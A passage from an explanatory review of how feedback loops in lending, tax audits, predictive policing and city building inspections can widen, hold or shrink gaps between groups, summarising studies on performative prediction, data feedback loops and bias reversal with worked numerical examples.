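Measuring equality of opportunity only among accepted applicants hides any gap between groups. Every good borrower among those applicants got a loan, so the measured gap is always zero.

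Their program therefore predicts the missing outcomes. This introduces an error that depends on the quality of the predictions and the share of people rejected. Suppose a lender rejects 80 percent of one group and underestimates those people's ability to repay by 10 percentage points. Its estimate for the whole group will be 8 points too low. If its estimate for another group is accurate, the measured gap between the groups will be wrong by 8 points.

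To reduce this error, the program weights past outcomes by the chance that at least one earlier version would have accepted the applicant. If three versions would have accepted someone with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2 and 0, that chance is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 1, or 28 percent. Outcomes from a group that the latest version would never accept can therefore still count if an earlier version might have accepted its members. The program also discourages large differences between accepted and rejected applicants.

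In a simulated lending test, the new method reduced the gap in opportunity to 0.03, from 0.38 under a program that only maximised profit. But profit fell by roughly 60 percent, from about 625 to 246. In a simulated school-admissions test, no method reached the target gap of 0.05, and the new one got to 0.12.

Valdrighi and colleagues also tried a version that rejected anyone with less than a 25 percent chance of acceptance. It still met the fairness target in lending, so the method can tolerate some cases with no chance of acceptance, at least in a simulation with simple rules. But each program trained on 500,000 decisions, about the number of complaints New York's Department of Buildings receives in five years. Valdrighi and colleagues acknowledge that learning through live decisions may be unacceptable where the stakes are high.

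### Who pays for the missing outcomes

Exploration gives the institution data but often burdens the people it selects. Keswani and colleagues note that a borrower who can't repay an exploratory loan may end up with a damaged credit record. In the IRS simulation, more than half of purely random audits found almost nothing, so most of the people audited had done little or nothing wrong.

Audits can be especially hard on poor families. About two-thirds of audits of Earned Income Tax Credit claimants take place before the IRS pays the refund, which it normally holds until the audit ends. If a taxpayer doesn't reply to a letter, the IRS generally rejects the claim. Elzayn and colleagues point out that failing to reply doesn't necessarily mean someone was ineligible, and that it is more common among Black taxpayers. A model trained on such audits could therefore treat an unanswered letter as a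 confirmed error.

The burden also depends on how an agency explores. Henderson and colleagues tested a method that favours returns with uncertain predictions. Predictions for rich taxpayers were less certain, so this method audited more high-income people than one that followed predictions alone, but it did not find more unpaid tax. In a city, predictions are likely to be least certain for neighbourhoods with few past inspections, so those neighbourhoods would get the extra visits, whether or not residents wanted them.

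Keswani and colleagues' method can deliberately explore underrepresented groups more, which speeds up learning about them but may also expose them to more mistakes. Yang and colleagues do not require exploration to be fair, and they acknowledge that its opportunities may not be shared evenly.

Even a welcome inspection makes someone else wait. If the city in the two-district example moved 45 of its inspections to random homes and assigned the rest by complaints alone, South would lose 15 visits to known hazards, and the random visits would find about one new hazard there. South would benefit only once the city used the results to correct for under-reporting. It would then get about 202 of the remaining 405 inspections, compared with 150 before the random visits began.

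## When the gap between groups grows, holds or shrinks

Every case so far involved records that were missing unevenly, but the gap between groups did not always grow.

| Case | What is missing | Do model outputs affect it? | Several rounds? | What happened to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kansas City streets, New York trees | Reports from some neighbourhoods | No | No | Measured once |
| Bogotá crime forecasts | Crimes that victims don't report | No in the first simulation, yes in FairSense | Simulated | Held in the first, grew in FairSense |
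| Oakland drug patrols | Crimes where officers don't go | Yes | Simulated | Held, grew or shrank, depending on crime rates and residents' reports |
| Baltimore patrols | Crimes that nobody detects or reports | Yes | Simulated for 300 days | Grew in some settings, shrank in others |
| New York building complaints | Unreported hazards, results of uninspected complaints | They would in real use | No | Narrowed in a one-round test |
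| Allegheny County calls | Outcomes of dismissed calls | Partly, since staff can override the score | Observed before and after the tool, with no confirmed retraining on affected data | Rose from 6.7 to 13.5 points, but fell from 5.0 to 3.4 after adjustment |
| Britain, Buenos Aires, Milwaukee | Reports from discouraged residents | No model | Residents observed over time | Unmeasured or disputed |
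| US tax audits | Results for unaudited returns | Not for the model trained on random audits | Observed over several tax years | Similar racial gap in several years from 2010 to 2018 |

None of these studies followed a real classifier through several rounds of training on records that its own outputs had affected. Allegheny County comes closest, but its wider unadjusted gap may have other causes. The evidence that retraining makes a gap grow comes from simulations and mathematics, so it depends on their assumptions.

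### A formula for the two districts

The three allocation rules for North and South fit a single formula. It is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated it for a real city. Let *r* be the ratio of North's inspections to South's in one round. In the next round, the ratio is

*r*<sub>next</sub> = *k* × *r*<sup>*a*</sup>

Here *k* is the ratio of the two reporting probabilities (0.6 / 0.3 = 2), and *a* is the strength of the feedback. A city would follow this formula if it multiplied each district's complaints by the previous round's confirmed hazards raised to the power *a*. As before, the districts have equal numbers of hazards, and every inspection of a complaint confirms a hazard.

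The table starts from a ratio of 2 to 1. In the last column, the city has corrected for reporting, so *k* is 1.

| Feedback *a* | First four rounds, *k* = 2 | Eventually, *k* = 2 | Eventually, *k* = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2, 2.8, 3.4, 3.7 | 4 | 1 |
| 1 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | No limit | 2 |
| 1.5 | 2, 5.7, 27, 279 | No limit | No limit |

When *a* is below 1, the ratio settles where *r* = *k* × *r*<sup>*a*</sup>, which gives

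*r* = *k*<sup>1/(1 − *a*)</sup>

With *k* = 2 and *a* = 0.5, that is 2² = 4. A city that started at 8 to 1 would also end up at 4 to 1, so its gap would shrink under the same rule. An auditor who saw the gap shrinking might conclude that the rule was fair, although it would leave South with a quarter of North's inspections.

Small differences in reporting can also lead to a large gap. If North's residents are 10 percent more likely to report a hazard, the ratio without feedback is 1.1. With feedback and *a* = 0.9, the ratio settles at 1.1<sup>10</sup>, or about 2.6.

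At *a* = 1, the ratio is multiplied by *k* in every round. If *k* is 1, the ratio stays at its starting value, much as the urn with equal crime rates preserves an old imbalance on average. Correcting for reporting would then stop the gap from growing but wouldn't reduce it.

When *a* is above 1, almost any initial gap eventually grows without limit. If *k* = 1 and *a* = 1.5, a starting ratio of 1.1 reaches about 2 after five rounds and 244 after ten. The gap can also favour the district that reports less. With *k* = 2 and *a* = 1.5, a ratio of exactly 0.25 would not change, but if North started with less than a quarter of South's inspections, South would eventually get nearly all inspections.

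Real ratios can't grow forever, because a district has a limited number of complaints and a city has a limited number of inspectors. The formula also ignores chance and assumes that *a* never changes, and it doesn't hold when inspections are random.

### When repeated retraining settles down

In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) studied a much more general version of this problem. They call a prediction performative if acting on it changes the outcome. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely.

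Let θ stand for a model's settings and *D*(θ) for the data that appear once an institution uses that model. Retraining then means choosing the settings with the lowest average loss on the data produced under the previous model:

θ<sub>next</sub> = argmin<sub>θ′</sub> E<sub>*Z* ~ *D*(θ)</sub>[ℓ(*Z*; θ′)]

A model is *stable* if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model again. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

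ε < γ / β

The number ε limits how far the data can move when the model's settings change by one unit. Distance here means the earth mover's distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other. The loss must also curve upwards at a rate of at least γ around its lowest point, which keeps each new model near the best fit. The number β limits how quickly the slope of the loss changes as the data or settings change.

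Under these conditions, each round multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is 0.6, less than 8 percent of the original distance remains after five rounds. This factor plays a similar role to *a* in the two-district formula, where the distance between the logarithm of the ratio and its final value shrinks by a constant factor each round. When εβ/γ is 1 or more, retraining can fail to converge, though it may still converge in some cases.

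A stable model can still leave a larger gap than there was before. Perdomo and colleagues' example of a biased coin whose odds depend on the prediction shows this if one treats its two cases as districts. Suppose that without a model, 60 percent of visits in district A and 40 percent in district B find a hazard. For every 10 points a prediction is above or below 50 percent, the true rate moves 3 points in the same direction.

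The first model predicts 60 and 40 percent, and the true rates become 63 and 37. The next model predicts those rates, which shifts them to 63.9 and 36.1. The rates settle at about 64.3 and 35.7, where the predictions are correct and retraining changes nothing. The gap between the groups has grown from 20 points to nearly 29.

The model with the lowest error after outcomes have responded to its predictions also differs from the stable model. It predicts 75 and 25 percent, which pushes the true rates to 67.5 and 32.5 percent and the gap to 35 points. Its predictions are off by 7.5 points, but its squared error is lower than the stable model's because it makes the outcomes easier to predict. A city that looked for the model with the smallest error would widen the gap even more than one that just retrained.

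### Cut-offs, accumulated records and newer results

Retraining may also never settle on stable predictions. In another of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, the outcome is 0 when the prediction is at least one-half and 1 when it is lower. Suppose inspectors visit a district only if its predicted hazard rate is at least 50 percent, and landlords in visited districts fix every boiler before the next round while landlords elsewhere let every boiler fail. With each retraining, a district's predicted rate would then switch between 100 percent and 0 percent, and inspectors would visit it every other round.

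*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) also points out that retraining can quickly become unstable if the response to the model isn't continuous. This is a reason to be cautious about sharp cut-offs such as the list of 50 hot spots in the Bogotá simulation.

The original theorem is hard to apply to city data. It assumes that using the same model at two different times produces the same data, but a city often adds new records to old ones, so the data also depend on earlier models. The version for finite samples also requires ε < γ / 2β and a number of new records that grows exponentially with the number of variables in each record. A city that records dozens of variables for each building couldn't collect that many.

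Later work has relaxed some of the conditions. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) shows that, under different assumptions about how data respond to the model, retraining can converge even when the loss isn't convex, as is usual for neural networks. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) describes a result by Farina and Perdomo for "no-regret" algorithms, whose average loss over time approaches that of the best single model in hindsight. A random choice among all the models such an algorithm has produced is approximately stable however the data respond, and the error is the total regret divided by the number of rounds.

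If the regret grows with the square root of the number of rounds, the error after 100 rounds is about a tenth of its value after one. A city that retrains every month would take more than eight years to complete 100 rounds. The result also guarantees only stability, and a stable rule can give South half as many inspections as North forever, as the two-district example shows.

### When a model's predictions become its training data

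Taori and Hashimoto (2022), in *Data Feedback Loops*, looked at how much of the new data comes from the model itself, whereas the analysis so far has been about how strongly the data respond to a model. In their setting, people label some new examples, the current model labels the rest, and both are added to the data for the next model.

If people label *h* examples per round and the model labels *p*, the total increase in bias can never exceed

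((*h* + *p*) / *h*) × δ

Here δ is the calibration error, the maximum amount by which the model's outputs can be more biased than its training data. The limit is 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples and 5δ if it labels 80 percent. The result assumes that δ does not increase as the dataset grows.

Taori and Hashimoto illustrate calibration with photos of women in hospitals who could be doctors or nurses. Suppose two-thirds of the training labels are "nurse" and nothing in the photos distinguishes the two. A model that always picks the likelier label will call every woman a nurse, which raises the share of "nurse" labels in the next dataset. A model that picks "nurse" two-thirds of the time will preserve the original proportions. Sending every inspector to the top-ranked district resembles the first model, while dividing inspectors in proportion to predicted risk resembles the second.

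In one experiment, researchers retrained an image classifier 90 times on a growing dataset in which half the pictures were of dogs. The share of pictures it labelled as dogs rose by 0.8 percent when the classifier supplied 80 percent of the new labels, and by 0.3 percent when it supplied half. Accuracy also improved, because the dataset was ten times larger by the end.

The second experiment went much worse. In a set of photos of activities such as cooking, about 70 percent of the people were labelled female, but the first model predicted "female" for 90 percent. After 16 rounds, that share had risen to 97 percent when the model supplied most of the new labels and 95 percent when it supplied half. The starting error was 20 points, so the formula allowed an increase of 100 points in the first case and 40 in the second, which is too loose to be a useful limit.

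City inspections differ from these experiments because an inspector's finding is a real outcome, not the model's guess. The two are more alike when analysts label every uninspected complaint "no hazard", because the model's decision to skip a case then determines its label. The limit applies only to drift away from the human labels. If those labels came from complaints that already under-represented South, even a perfectly calibrated model would preserve South's disadvantage.

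In *Prisoners of Their Own Devices*, Pombal, Saleiro and colleagues (2022) tested this kind of labelling on more than 500,000 real bank account applications. A bank never learns whether an application it blocked was fraudulent, but commonly records it as fraud when training the next model. The researchers had the true outcomes, so they could repeat this practice over four monthly rounds and count the honest people each model flagged.

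Each model was set to flag 5 percent of honest applicants, as measured by the bank's faulty records. Among older applicants, the true share of honest people flagged rose from 8 percent in the first round to 30 percent in the last. For younger applicants, the paper prints 15 percent for both rounds, but its text describes a threefold rise. The gap between age groups grew, and the bank would not have seen this in its records.

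Pombal and colleagues then gave each group its own threshold, chosen to equalise the error rates in the faulty records. The true gap still tended to widen. When they dropped older records, the bank's estimate of its error rate became more accurate, but the gap between groups grew. This is stronger evidence than an invented city provides, because the applications and outcomes were real, but four rounds are too few to show where the gap would end up.

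### Forty generations of classifiers

Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024), in *Fairness Feedback Loops*, ran the process for longer. They trained the first image classifier on labels from a separate model, which they treated as correct, and each later classifier on labels from the one before it. They ran 40 generations on two sets of coloured digits and between 5 and 10 on two sets of faces.

Accuracy on the digits fell by 10 to 15 percent over the 40 generations. On one of the two digit sets, two measures of unfairness rose by about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The first compares how often each group gets the favourable label, and the second, equalized odds, compares the groups' true-positive and false-positive rates. On a set of faces chosen for its balance of race and gender, accuracy dropped from 57 percent to chance within 10 generations, so balanced starting data did not prevent the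 drop.

Fresh data slowed the decline considerably. In one version, half of each generation's training data came from the original dataset. People who get poor results may leave, as in Hashimoto's participation model, so Wyllie and colleagues changed the mix of groups and labels in that half to match the previous classifier's predictions. The fresh data therefore contained some of that classifier's bias.

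They also tried choosing training examples so that each combination of group and label appeared equally often. On one digit dataset, this reduced the difference between groups in favourable labels. But after about 15 generations, the difference in equalized odds increased, because it was still calculated from the original, uneven labels.

Each classifier appeared almost 100 percent accurate and perfectly fair when Wyllie and colleagues tested it against its predecessor's labels. The same kind of test could mislead a city that checks a new model against the previous model's decisions.

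A shrinking gap can also be a sign that a model has stopped distinguishing between cases. Xie and Zhang (2024), in *Automating Data Annotation under Strategic Human Agents*, modelled applicants who improve themselves to meet the last classifier's standard. The classifier accepts more applicants than are qualified and labels everyone it accepts as qualified, so the next version accepts even more applicants. If people label too few of the new cases, the classifier eventually accepts everyone. In several of their tests, this tended to happen with 5 human labels for every 100 from the model.

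If everyone in two groups came to be accepted, the gap in acceptance rates would disappear, even if the groups were still unequally qualified. Xie and Zhang also find that requiring fairness in every round may not help the disadvantaged group in the long run. A city with 900 complaints and 450 inspection visits can't inspect every complaint, so a model that overestimates the risk in one district takes visits away from another.

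### Five kinds of loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, reviewed 27 papers and sorted feedback loops by what a decision changes. Most of the civic cases fit their categories:

| Type of loop | What the decision changes | Civic example |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Who takes part | Residents stop reporting after the city ignores them |
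| Individual | What people or places are really like | Patrols deter crime |
| Feature | The information that goes into the model | An investigation adds to a family's file |
| Outcome | The result that the model tries to predict | An investigation leads to a removal that would not otherwise have happened |
| Machine-learning model | Which results enter the training data | Patrols find crime only where officers go |

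The type of loop affects what a correction can do. Weighting inspection results by their chance of being collected can correct the last loop but not the first, because it can't restore complaints that residents no longer make. An individual loop such as deterrence may even spread patrols out.

Pagan and colleagues conclude that loops can preserve, strengthen or reduce bias. They add that a loop that amplifies changes does not always run out of control, because limits elsewhere in the system can stop it.

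In one of their simulations, an online platform started with 496 users from one group and 504 from another. The second group was less interested in a particular item. People who didn't get a recommendation for it left, and their replacements tended to come from whichever group was larger. After 10,000 steps, the second group had 89 users, or 9 percent of the total, and its share then stayed about the same.

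Most systems contain several loops at once, which makes it hard to know which one matters most. She and colleagues built FairSense to find out by simulating many combinations of settings. Besides the policing simulation based on Bogotá, they tested loans and a score for the risk of opioid misuse:

| Simulation | Combinations of settings | Simulated histories | Setting that mattered most | Share of variation it explained |
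|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 768 | 6,844 | The lender's aim | 77% |
| Opioid risk | 168 | 1,780 | The type of model | 97% |
| Policing | 105 | 2,304 | Discovery rate outside hot spots | 69% |

In the loan simulation, lenders that maximised profit produced less long-term unfairness than lenders that equalised opportunity in each round. A fairness rule can lead a bank to approve more people who then default, which lowers their credit scores and their chances of getting another loan. In the opioid simulation, the average gap between men's and women's risk scores rose from 0.25 to 2.86 percent, and the choice between two common types of model mattered more than any assumption about patients or doctors.

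For policing, the discovery rate inside hot spots explained only 5 percent of the variation, far less than the rate outside them. The settings with the least unfairness also led police to discover fewer crimes overall. Every run used the same type of forecast and exactly 50 hot spots, so the study can't show whether a different model or a softer cut-off would have prevented the gap from growing.

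### When past bias helps the neglected group

Rambachan and Roth (2019), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, show that a model trained on biased decisions can reverse the bias instead of repeating it. In their main example, police search pedestrians for contraband, and the data contain results only for the people they searched.

Suppose there are 100 white and 100 Black pedestrians with identical records. In each group, 50 behave suspiciously, which officers notice but don't record. Contraband is carried by 30 percent of the suspicious pedestrians and 10 percent of the others, so the true rate is 20 percent in both groups. Because of bias, officers search every Black pedestrian but only the suspicious white pedestrians. They find contraband on 15 of the 50 white people they search (30 percent) and 20 of the 100 Black people (20 percent).

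A model trained on these searches would rate the white pedestrians as riskier. If police then searched everyone with a predicted risk above 25 percent, they would search only white people. Rambachan and Roth call this bias reversal. They prove that, under their assumptions, the more biased the officers are against a group, the lower the risk the trained model assigns to it.

The result depends on what the analyst trains the model to predict. If the analyst counts unsearched people as carrying nothing, the rates become 15 percent for white people and 20 percent for Black people, and the model reproduces the officers' bias. A model that predicts whom officers will search also reproduces it, because they searched half of one group and all of the other.

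Rambachan and Roth tested this on New York's stop-and-frisk records from 2008 to 2013, using stops that included a search. They treated the officers' stated reasons as the unrecorded information, then deleted some search results to simulate different amounts of bias. As the simulated bias against Black people increased, fewer Black people appeared in the riskier half of the model's predictions. With either of the other two labels, the number rose as the bias increased.

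The same reversal can help a group that was selected too rarely, as in the building-complaint example, where inspectors follow up on fewer complaints from area B but pick the most serious ones.

Reversal applies only if past decision-makers used unrecorded information that helped predict the outcome, and if their bias affected whom they selected but not what they wrote down afterwards. An officer who invents evidence breaks the second condition. The model must also be trained only on selected cases, and its data must include each person's group or other records from which the group can be inferred. Otherwise, the effect on the two groups can go either way.

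Even then, reversal doesn't make the model fair. In the pedestrian example, the two groups were equally risky, so a rule that searched only white people would also be wrong.

It is unlikely to last through many rounds of retraining either. Once a model selects cases using only recorded facts, the unrecorded clues no longer affect who enters the new data. If the model still selects some cases of every kind, new results will gradually correct the estimates. If it stops selecting one kind altogether, the old estimate for that kind will stay in place.

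### Measuring the conditions for growth

A city can check for the conditions that make a gap grow without first running a system for years. It can start by checking for unequal recording, either by comparing complaints with a survey or by counting repeat reports where they are independent. Small errors don't always matter. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* describes a test in which Brantingham removed or added between 2 and 20 percent of crimes to imitate officers who downgrade or upgrade offences. Removing crimes changed the forecasting model noticeably only when the bias was substantial, but adding 10 percent was enough to do so.

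Unequal recording alone keeps a gap constant. For the gap to grow, the model's outputs must usually affect later records or residents' willingness to report. A city can look for this in the inspection ratios from three successive rounds. In the two-district formula,

*a* = log(*r*<sub>3</sub> / *r*<sub>2</sub>) / log(*r*<sub>2</sub> / *r*<sub>1</sub>)

Ratios of 2, 2.83 and 3.36 give *a* = 0.5, which would mean the gap is growing but will settle. The city can calculate *a* without knowing how many hazards went unreported. But the ratios, like complaint counts, can't separate differences in reporting from differences in need. With few inspections, chance could also change the answer completely, so a real city would need more than three rounds.

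The gap also depends on whether the model learns from counts of confirmed hazards or from hazards found *per visit*. Labelling uninspected cases "no hazard" has the same effect as using counts. Removing the total number of complaints from the inputs may not be enough. In *Scaling the Queue*, repeat complaints and neighbourhood statistics predicted violations better than raw complaint volume, but those inputs can also depend on how readily people call.

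These errors are more serious when inspection capacity is scarce, especially with a sharp cut-off. A wrong ranking mostly changes the order of visits if a city can inspect almost every complaint, but if it can inspect only the top 5 percent, a complaint scored just below the cut-off gets no visit and produces no new record. To measure how much small scoring errors matter, the city can raise or lower each district's scores by a few percent and count how many visits would move. It can also check how many cases just below the cut-off were inspected in recent rounds.

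Finally, the city can calculate what share of its new training records would have existed whatever the model had recommended. In Taori and Hashimoto's formula, raising this independent share from 5 to 10 percent halves the limit on added bias, from 20δ to 10δ, while raising it from 50 to 55 percent lowers the limit only from 2δ to about 1.8δ. The first few independent records therefore help the most, provided that they don't all come from people who were already likely to complain.
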